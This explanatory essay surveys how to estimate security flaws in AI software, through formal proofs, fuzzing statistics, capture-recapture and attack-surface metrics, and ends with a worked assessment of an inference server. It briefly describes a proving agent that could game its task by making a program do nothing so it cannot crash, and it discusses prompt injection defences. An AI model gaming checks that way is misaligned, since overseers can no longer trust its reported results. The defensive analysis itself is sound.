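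A good tool can look inaccurate because, as Elder and colleagues warn, an apparent false alarm may be a real flaw that the creators of the test set missed. A supplier that advertises a scanner with 90% recall should therefore say how people found the flaws in the test set.

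## Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, people state a property of a program as a theorem and prove it mathematically, so the result applies even to inputs that nobody has tried. Automated tools ran the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without supplying the one value that makes it fail. A proof that the line was safe would have had to cover that value. A valid proof rules out missed flaws within the theorem's conditions, but a buyer still has to ask whether those conditions match the software in use.

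### The parts of a proof

Suppose a library hands out data in pieces from a block of memory that holds *cap* bytes. It keeps a position, *pos*, which starts at 0. When a caller asks for *len* bytes, the library copies *n* bytes, where *n* is the smaller of *len* and *cap* − *pos*, and adds *n* to *pos*.

The library should never read past the end of the block. Each copy ends at *pos* + *n*, which is also the new position. Because *n* is at most *cap* − *pos*, the new position is never beyond *cap*. The position starts inside the block and no read can move it out, so the library is safe after any number of reads of any size, whereas a tester could only sample these combinations.

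A machine-checked version of this argument has four parts. The specification states the property, in this case that no read goes past the end. A model describes the machine, including what each instruction does to memory. The proof derives the specification from the program and the model in small steps. A checker such as Rocq or Lean tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. People have to trust the specification, the model and the checker, but they don't have to read the proof.

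This division of labour makes it safe to let a language model write the proof. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. People have to trust the specifications and a processor model, which total about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proof.

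A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem, because Lean lets a file define its own notation and assume new axioms. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that compares the file with a separate copy of the theorem and rejects unapproved axioms. For speed, the tool does not recheck everything from scratch, so a file that inserts unchecked statements directly into Lean's working environment could get past it, though stricter tools exist. A supplier that advertises a proof should therefore publish the exact theorem and name the tool that checked it.

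### seL4 and the Spectre leak

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the effort as roughly two person-years to build it and 20 to verify it. According to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof.

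In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved that the seL4 microkernel enforces a given security policy on the flow of information. Under the theorem, a program cannot read or alter another program's data unless the policy allows it. Böhme's survey of security guarantees describes the proof as a milestone, because nobody had proved such a property for a fast, industrial-strength microkernel before.

About four years later, researchers showed that a hardware leak called Spectre violated the confidentiality guarantee. Processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and executing that path early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some data may remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time its own memory reads to determine what is in the cache and infer a secret it cannot read directly.

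The theorem was still true of the model. But the model left out how running ahead affects timing, so information could leak from the real machine by a route that did not exist in the model. A longer proof from the same model would not have revealed the problem.

To recover the guarantee, seL4's developers would have to prove that execution time does not depend on secrets, and Böhme explains why that property is hard to define. One rule about branches would stop Spectre, but Meltdown, a related leak, requires another rule about the cache, and future processors may require more. The task is easier for small programs. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written by language models, comes with proofs that its running time does not depend on secrets. Those proofs rely on models of six instruction sets, and a processor optimization that the models omit could still leak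 secrets.

Proofs can also cover hardware. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports a proof, mostly written by AI agents, that a processor design matches the description of its instructions for any number of cores. Such a proof does not rule out Spectre attacks unless the description includes timing, because a processor vulnerable to Spectre still computes the right results.

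### Other ways that guarantees fail

A proof can also omit a property because nobody thought to require it. Google's Markup tool for Android let users crop a picture but only marked the unwanted part as cropped, leaving the data in the file. Someone who cropped out a credit card number could still have sent it. A valid proof that the tool displayed the cropped picture correctly would not have ruled out this leak.

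Assumptions cause similar trouble. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two hardware security designs that came with proofs. They identified nine assumptions, such as that all components use the same key size, and showed how to attack the designs through each one. Kang and colleagues found a false axiom in the proof of CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts among the first major successes of large-scale verification. The false axiom could make a compiled program compute an unexpected result.

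A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program. For example, a C compiler may delete a check for numbers that grow too large, because the language's rules let the compiler assume that this never happens. Proving properties of the compiled program avoids this problem, though defective memory chips and processor bugs can still make the program misbehave.

Even a sound theorem can mislead people who do not understand it. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Few buyers will spend that long, and many will know only that the software is described as "verified".

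Böhme concludes that people must assume that any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. The survey's examples show that proofs can fail, but Böhme chose them because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often verified software fails. Böhme recommends treating each successful attack as a counterexample rather than a reason to give up on proofs. Developers should fix the software, find out why the proof missed the flaw, and then correct the specification or the model.

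### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

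The team avoided writing specifications by hand. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short test program that passes generated bytes to the library. The team compiled the harness and the library into one program, with detectors that turn memory errors into crashes. Their software then generated the theorem that this program never crashes, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it.

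When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. An agent could cheat by changing the program to do nothing, so that it cannot crash. To discourage this, the team penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited the changes. Lim and colleagues report that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, a size that fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a memory overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. The proof does not apply if an operator still runs an unpatched release.

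The theorem has precise limits:

| | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failure | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Timing leaks and wrong results that no assertion checks |
| Machine | One thread, with all code in one file, on modelled RISC-V and Linux | Multiple threads, libraries loaded at run time, other processors and hardware faults |

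Some test programs also check results, such as whether data is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the proofs cover those checks too. The theorem is still much narrower than seL4's, so its few weeks of work are not directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years.

Lim and colleagues object mainly to the choice of test programs. In their invented example, a faulty version of the library that returns data in pieces limits each copy to *cap* bytes instead of *cap* − *pos*. The test program opens a block, reads once and closes it. One read from position 0 is always safe, so the theorem is true. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block reads 16 bytes past the end.

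To measure the gap, the researchers examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. The test programs called an average of 22.1% of a library's public functions, but a few libraries with high coverage raise that average, and the median is only 9.4%. These figures count only functions that the test program calls by name. A single call to a parser may run much of the code it relies on, so the proofs probably cover a larger share of the code, including many of the parts that handle untrusted data.

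Lim and colleagues wrote broader test programs that make calls in any legal order, which raised the average to 89.3%. Testing the libraries with these programs exposed new bugs. Nobody has yet published proofs for the broader programs, which are harder to verify because the prover has to find facts that stay true through any sequence of calls, such as that *pos* never exceeds *cap*.

The choice of machine also limits the result. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with glibc, a more complicated system library than the one in the proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program with glibc. Such a proof is much harder. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the glibc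 version used on the processor in the x86 proof. That proof assumes this exact processor model, a single thread and no outside interference with the program.

### How far proofs reach into AI software

A loader for model files is a good candidate for proof. Its developers could require that, for every file up to a set size, it returns a model or reports an error, and never touches memory outside its own blocks. The method used on the 123 libraries suits C and C++ code like llama.cpp's. If the test program had sent requests to copy no elements, the method could have exposed the RPC server's November flaw, in which such a copy skipped a safety check. The method would have missed the flaw in llama-server's sleep feature, which needs two things to happen at once.

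A proof that software never crashes also does not rule out unsafe deserialization, because a server may run a command hidden in a pickle file and still finish normally. Developers would need to prove a different property, such as that no file can make the loader call a function outside a short list. They could also switch to a data-only format and prove the new parser safe.

Replacing a component with a verified one is becoming practical. *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents implemented the zlib compression format and proved the implementation correct in Lean. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced a verified interpreter for part of Python, the language of many AI servers. Its developers still ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the verified interpreter and the standard one. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly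 850 mismatches involved known edge cases. Such tests are useful even after a proof because they can reveal errors in the specification.

Proving one component secure may do little to make the whole server more secure. Suppose, as an invented example, that the file loader has a 30% chance of containing an exploitable flaw and the rest of the server, independently, has an 86% chance. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.7 × 0.14, or about 90%. A proof that ruled out any exploitable flaw in the loader would lower that chance only to 86%.

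Work on AI libraries has mostly used formal methods to find bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude translate the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, into Lean and sometimes TLA+, another formal language. This led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but point out that it does not prove the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification.

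Some steps inside an inference server have an exact specification. For example, top-K sampling limits the choice of the next token to the K most likely ones, so anyone can check whether the server kept the right ones. Theorem explains how tests generated from this definition would have caught a bug in Anthropic's version. A machine-checked proof could also start from this definition.

Proofs can establish much more than the absence of crashes when people agree on what security means. For example, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that Signal's unmodified code authenticates the people in a conversation and can recover its security after an attacker has obtained its keys. Cryptographers had already defined both properties. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks such as timing leaks among the proof's exclusions.

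There is no agreed specification for a proof of security against prompt injection. Böhme explains that a defence needs a precise line between what an attacker must never be able to do and what a user must always be able to do. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the agent has to follow text that someone else wrote. A rule that the email must never affect the agent's actions would forbid this legitimate request, while a ban on certain phrases is easy to evade.

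Developers can still prove properties of the program around the model. They can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text, as Microsoft's red team advises, and prove that no output can make the program send a message to an address outside an approved list. The theorem would cover every prompt injection without anyone having to define one. But an injected instruction could make the agent send false or private information to an approved address.

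## Estimating the parts that have not been probed

Proofs cover only a few components of AI software, and tests of the rest miss some flaws. An assessor can estimate how many were missed, much as ecologists estimate how many species a survey overlooked. The methods for doing this rely on assumptions about how people or programs search for flaws, and those assumptions often don't hold in security testing.

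### Measuring exposure

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) presents a way to compare the attack surfaces of similar programs. The method counts the functions that take in data from outside the program or send data out, the channels through which outsiders connect, and the stored data, such as files, that both the program and an outsider can use. Each item's weight is the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it.

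To set the weights for two mail servers, the researchers gave root privilege a damage value of 5 and an ordinary user's privilege a 3. They gave access without a login an effort value of 1 and access with a login a 3. A function that runs as root therefore counts 5/1 = 5 if it needs no login, and 5/3, or about 1.7, if it does.

One of the servers, Courier, had 56 entries with a weight of 5/1, 31 with 5/3 and 142 with 3/3, which gives a function score of about 474. (The printed total is 522, which doesn't match the counts.) The other, Cyrus, scored lower for functions, at 384, and for stored data, at 67 against 72, but higher for channels, at 3.25 against 2.25. The method keeps the three scores separate, so a buyer has to decide which kind of exposure matters most.

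The scales are a matter of judgement, and changing them can reverse a ranking. With one set of values, the file servers ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD scored 350 and 445 for functions. With another set, ProFTPD scored 1,785 and Wu-FTPD scored 1,672. The choice of values hardly matters when one program has far more entry points than the other, as Courier did.

A large attack surface means that an attacker could probably exploit any existing flaws with less effort and do more damage. Manadhata and colleagues stress that it does not mean a program has many flaws. The measurement omits side channels, such as the one used in the timing attack on vLLM's stored prompts. It can also miss optional features, because the researchers found the channels by watching each program run with its default settings. For example, the same procedure would have recorded LMCache's socket as open only to the local machine.

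*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily making the system safer. The survey also discusses counting only the parts of the surface that attackers have used in the past. That may help explain old incidents, but attackers may later use other parts.

Any estimate of the unprobed parts starts from a list of what to look for, and such lists have been far from complete. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) compiled a longer one from public vulnerability records. Earlier research had covered only 6.7% of the code-level components on it. Because this list is drawn from disclosed flaws, it may still lack routes that nobody has yet attacked.

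Exposure is still a good guide to where to search. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* used crash records from Windows 8 to identify program files that handle outside data. These made up 48.4% of the files but contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about 19 times as many per file as the rest. Part of the difference may be because people search exposed code more thoroughly.

### What a fuzzer's rare discoveries reveal

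A week of fuzzing without a crash still provides evidence about what the fuzzer missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each test input as an animal caught in a survey and each behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. If many behaviours have appeared only once, the fuzzer has probably missed others.

The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour at roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tried. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 50 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 50/1,000,000, or one in 20,000.

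This works because any of the million inputs could have come last. The last input reveals a new behaviour only if no other input has shown the same behaviour. That is true of 50 of the million inputs, so the next input should have about a 50 in a million chance of revealing a new behaviour. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than about 0.00005.

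A second formula estimates how many behaviours the fuzzer could find in total. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Böhme applied both formulas to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared once and 70 twice, so the formula estimated that about 1,430 paths were still undiscovered.

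| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Estimated total | Chance of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | About 6,370 | 1 in 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | About 5,090 | About 5,200 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 | Not stated |

Böhme suggests that a tester who saw the 24-hour figures should probably stop, because the fuzzer seemed to have found 98% of the paths within its reach. But by the end of the week the fuzzer had found about 300 more paths, nearly three times the estimated number remaining. None of them led to a crash, so stopping early would have done no known harm in this case.

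Forecasts of code coverage can fail in the same way. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and the formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes. Actual coverage was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had suddenly reached a new area of the code. Forecasts made after an hour or more were usually accurate to within one percentage point.

Such jumps occur because most modern fuzzers adapt. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations of it, so the chance of reaching a particular flaw rises during the run. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that this chance stays constant. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzers greatly underestimate the risk when applied to adaptive ones. An engineer who relied on these estimates might need to run the fuzzer for orders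 of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections, and *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later tested both on eight programs. The first considers only the inputs run since the fuzzer last reached new code. Its estimates of the chance of a discovery were still at least 100 times too low for every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each saved input and combines them. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or about 33 times with Lee and Böhme's improvement. Overestimating the chance is safer than underestimating it, but neither correction is precise.

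Lee and Böhme found a different error in estimates for non-adaptive fuzzers. One input can reach hundreds of new blocks of code, so counting every block exaggerates the chance that another input will find something new. They count inputs instead. After a day of fuzzing the font library FreeType, 425 blocks had been reached by only one input each, but just 59 inputs accounted for all of them. In a second run of equal length, 58 inputs reached new code. Even the corrected estimate, which is for reaching new code, can far exceed the chance of finding a new bug. In four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, it was roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the measured chance of finding a new one.

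Another suggestion is to keep fuzzing until the number of behaviours seen exactly twice reaches the number seen exactly once. A tester following this rule would have continued fuzzing libjpeg-turbo after 24 hours, when 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice. Nobody had established whether estimates become reliable once the rule is met, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to test this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*.

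Even a perfect estimate would cover only the bugs this fuzzer can find. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, note that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. If a test program never opens the socket between two machines, its results provide no evidence about that socket, however many inputs it runs. The fuzzer must also detect the failures it triggers. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of an input that grants an attacker extra privileges without causing a crash.

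There is also an old objection to extrapolating from software tests at all. An engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but Rushby pointed out in 1992 that changing one bit can make a program behave entirely differently. Böhme answers that the Good-Turing estimate does not assume smoothness, only that inputs keep arriving in the same way. That assumption holds for a random fuzzer but not for an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately.

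### Comparing two reviews

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), the method was introduced to software inspections in 1992.

Suppose two teams independently review an inference server. One finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, three of which the first team also found, so they have found 19 in all. The second team found three of the first team's 12, or a quarter. If the 10 flaws it found are also a quarter of all the flaws in the server, the total is 40.

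With so small an overlap, this simple calculation tends to be too high. Chapman's correction, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to a different kind of search, adds one to each number before dividing and subtracts one at the end:

(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 ≈ 35

About 16 flaws would then remain unfound. The standard error is about 11, so a rough 95% range for the total runs from the 19 already found to about 56. This range accounts for random variation but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

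The method assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones. For example, a server might have 10 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. Each team has a 60% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds six easy flaws and six hard ones, and the two teams have 3.6 easy flaws and 0.6 hard ones in common. The estimate is therefore 12 × 12 / 4.2, or about 34 flaws, although the server has 70.

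Capture-recapture has also produced underestimates in real software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute these to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. They improved the results with a correction based on experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with too few inspectors and that the underestimates could be substantial, so two teams are a weak basis for an estimate.

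The penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues allows a rough check of such estimates. Testers with a language model reported 104 different findings, testers without one reported 62, and 46 were the same. From that overlap, Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 140 findings. The two groups had found 120 of them, or 86%. If that were right, about three of the 22 findings from the model working alone should have been new, but eight were. Comparing the model's findings with those of the two groups combined raises the estimate to about 185, although the model may have looked for different things.

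Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of flaws when searchers look for different things. In Elder and colleagues' study of medical-records software, exploratory testing found 185 flaws and static analysis found 823, with only one in common. Chapman's formula would give an estimate of more than 76,000 flaws from those counts. The method therefore works best with similar searches of the same code.

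The teams must also recognise when they have found the same flaw. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have a similar problem, because a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If the two teams describe one of their three shared flaws so differently that nobody notices the match, the estimate for the server rises from 35 to 47.

Researchers have started to apply the method to AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it on incomplete logs of what an agent did, and tests it on synthetic data. Two copies of the same language model are a poor pair of reviewers, though, because they probably miss the same flaws.

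### Rediscovery and planted flaws

Another measure of search effort is how often people independently find a flaw that somebody else already knows about. Two 2017 studies produced very different estimates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret zero-days and their exploits, and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws, largely from browsers and phone software, and estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20%.

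The rates differ partly because the flaws were selected differently. People who keep zero-days for later use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public bug records come from products that many people search. A flaw in an obscure AI library could be rediscovered less often than either rate suggests, because nobody is looking for it.

If the rates stayed constant, outsiders would have about an 11% chance of finding a given flaw within two years at the lower rate, and a 36% chance at the 20% rate. If they found none in that time, a 90% estimate that the software has a flaw would fall only to 89% or 85%, respectively.

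These rates also predate AI-assisted searches. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile apps, has a reference list of 24 vulnerabilities, of which at least one agent found 19 (79%). The project itself had discovered 23 of the 24, so the figure does not show how often unrelated searchers find the same flaws. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers with a language model found 74% of what the unaided testers had found, but everyone was searching the same small network for eight hours. Rediscovery is probably faster now than in 2017 for heavily searched programs, but none of these figures gives a yearly rate for 2026.

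An organisation can measure detection more directly by planting flaws and counting how many its testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method and a variant in which reviewers leave known flaws unfixed to see whether another team finds them. If testers find 14 of 20 planted flaws, their detection probability for similar flaws is about 70%. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. The work should take place on a test copy so that customers never run the flawed version. *Vulnerability Forecasting* cautions that such estimates may have little value when developers add new flaws faster than they fix old ones.

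### Forecasting rare model failures

A company may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then receive a billion from its users. If 3,000 test prompts produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion prompts.

In 2025 Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published a more informative method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, even if that probability is tiny, instead of recording only whether it did. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. The researchers then look at how the highest probability grows as they test more prompts.

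Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so testing ten times as many prompts brought the logarithm one-third closer to zero. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, predicts this pattern for many distributions. For the worst of a million prompts, the logarithm would be about −2.7 and the chance of failure about 6.5%.

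| Prompts | Worst prompt's chance of causing a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sending each of the first 1,000 prompts once would be very unlikely to reveal a failure, but testers can use the trend to anticipate one. Jones and colleagues could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Extrapolating from 3,000 test prompts to a billion would mean predicting behaviour at more than 300,000 times as many.

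The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Ordinary users may change their habits slowly, so a company can repeat the test with fresh samples. But attackers deliberately search for the worst prompt and can send it repeatedly once they find it. They may also use a route the sample left out, such as a document that the agent reads. A low forecast is therefore evidence only about accidental failures, though a high one is a reason to expect attacks to succeed too.

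### Signs from project practices

When nobody has tested a program, an assessor can look at how its developers work. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, checks a project's repository for practices such as code review, fuzzing and a policy for reporting flaws. It scores each practice from 0 to 10.

These scores predict reported vulnerabilities poorly. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) tested the scores on Python and JavaScript packages. Its models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. This does not mean that good practices cause vulnerabilities, since well-run projects are often popular and a clear reporting policy encourages people to report what they find. Because the study counted only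 reported vulnerabilities, it cannot show how much the practices help.

*LibVulnWatch* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to assess 20 AI libraries for about $0.10 each. The agents gathered evidence from repositories, documentation and vulnerability databases, then scored each library from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) in five areas. For security, 17 libraries scored 1 and the other three scored 3. Such uniform scores may be a fair warning about the field, but they do little to help a buyer choose between libraries.

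The security score also favors software that few people have examined, because a 5 requires, among other things, no CVEs in the past 24 months, while critical or multiple CVEs lead to a 1. PyTorch and vLLM, which many people examine, received a 1, while two agent frameworks, Stagehand and Google's Agent Development Kit, were among the three with a 3. The newer frameworks may be better written, or people may have searched them less for vulnerabilities. However, Wu and colleagues sensibly treat missing information, such as the absence of a security policy, as a sign of high risk.

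For most libraries, the agents' reports covered 55% to 88% of the applicable Scorecard checks. This coverage measures agreement with another checklist, not the ability to predict flaws. Practices are more useful as evidence about particular steps. For example, continuous fuzzing makes memory errors more likely to be detected, and a record of quick repairs suggests that a newly reported flaw won't stay open for long. Neither justifies treating an unexamined socket as safe.

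### One inference server, from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to offer customers an AI service that runs on version 1.4 of a hypothetical inference server. The server is eight months old and has no reported vulnerabilities. It answers web requests, reads images, downloads models from a public website, stores computed results in a cache folder and passes messages between machines through a socket. The model it runs can also read documents and call tools.

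The assessor begins by listing these surfaces and recording who has searched each one, for how long and in which version. The assessor then estimates how likely each surface was, before the search, to have an exploitable flaw. Comparable software provides only a rough starting point. In the Ada Logics audit, 13 of 25 AI projects had a CVE from the previous two years, but that figure describes whole projects and counts only published flaws. The assessor therefore gives a wide probability range for each surface and states that it is a judgement.

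Two testers have spent 80 hours each on the web paths without finding a flaw. On a test copy, they found 11 of 20 planted flaws, so the assessor puts their probability of detecting a flaw at 40% to 70%. The starting estimate of the probability that the web paths contain a flaw is also 40% to 70%. Since the testers found none, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 17% if the assessor uses the lowest starting estimate and the highest detection probability, or to 58% with the highest starting estimate and the lowest detection probability.

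An adaptive fuzzer has run 400 million inputs through the image parser without finding a flaw. Forty behaviours appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows something new is one in 10 million. The assessor doesn't use this as the probability of a flaw, because the fuzzer adapts and an attacker chooses inputs. To measure how well the fuzzer detects flaws, the assessor runs it on older versions of similar parsers, where it finds 13 of 20 flaws that developers later repaired. If the fuzzer's chance of detecting a flaw is 50% to 80%, its failure to find one lowers the estimated probability that the image parser has a flaw from 30–60% to 8–43%.

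Two reviewers have examined the model-file loader. One found six flaws and the other found five, with three in common, and the developers fixed all eight. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 1.5 flaws that neither reviewer found. Both reviewers were probably more likely to find the easy flaws, which would make this estimate too low, so the assessor uses a range of 1.5 to 3 and guesses that half of these are exploitable. That leaves an average of 0.75 to 1.5 exploitable flaws. If the number of exploitable flaws follows a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of at least one is 53% to 78%.

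Nobody has examined the socket or the cache folder, so their starting estimates don't change.

| Surface | Status | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web paths | Examined, nothing found | 40–70% | 17–58% |
| Image parser | Examined, nothing found | 30–60% | 8–43% |
| Model-file loader | Examined, eight flaws fixed | Not estimated | 53–78% |
| Socket between machines | **Not examined** | 30–80% | 30–80% |
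| Cache folder | **Not examined** | 20–60% | 20–60% |
| Text that the model reads | Known weakness, no complete fix | Assume an attack works | Assume an attack works |

The cache folder and the web paths have almost the same final range, but one range is based on 160 hours of testing and the other only on analogy. Without the status column, a manager might think that somebody had tested both.

Excluding the text that the model reads, the chance of at least one exploitable flaw is between 80% and 99.6% if the surfaces are independent. They probably aren't, because the same developers wrote most of them. But even if the flaws overlapped as much as possible, the lower figure could not fall below the loader's 53%, so the company should plan for a break-in.

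Suppose someone spends a week testing the socket, has a 60% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and finds nothing. The estimated chance of a flaw would fall from 30–80% to about 15–62%, which is still too high for a port that strangers can reach. Closing the port to other machines would protect it from them immediately.

To decide what to change, the assessor uses Manadhata and colleagues' ratio of damage to effort. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists what attackers could do with an unprotected inference server, including using its expensive processors and stealing or poisoning models. The company lowers the server's damage value from 5 to 2 by moving it from root to a restricted account. Effort is 1 for anyone who can reach the surface, 3 for someone with a customer key or an ordinary account on the machine, and 5 for someone who must first get past a barrier that only administrators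 control.

| Surface | Exposure at first | Change besides the restricted account | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web paths | 5/3 = 1.7 | None; customers need access | 2/3 = 0.7 |
| Image parser | 5/3 = 1.7 | Separate process with no network access | 2/3 = 0.7, with less damage possible |
| Model-file loader | 5/1 = 5 | Load only files with an approved fingerprint | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Socket between machines | 5/1 = 5 | Run on one machine and block the port | 2/5 = 0.4 |
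| Cache folder | 5/3 = 1.7 | Let only the server's account write to it | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The loader and the socket had the highest exposure, so the company changes them before launch. It then checks from another machine that the port is closed. The probabilities in the first table stay the same, because the changes make any remaining flaws harder to reach or less damaging but don't repair them.

The model needs different limits, because the company assumes that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. The agent may read only documents that the current customer is allowed to see, and a person must approve any payment or deletion. The company keeps its other passwords and provider keys off the server, so an intruder who takes it over cannot collect them there. It also blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses. These measures give some protection against attack routes that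 the assessor forgot to list, which none of the methods here can quantify.

The company first opens the service to 50 customers whose data is not sensitive. Adding a second machine would require the socket, so before doing that, the company pays for a test of that connection and adds a shared secret to each message. When version 1.5 replaces the image parser with a rewritten one, the assessor changes the parser's status back to "not examined" and returns its estimate to 30–60%.
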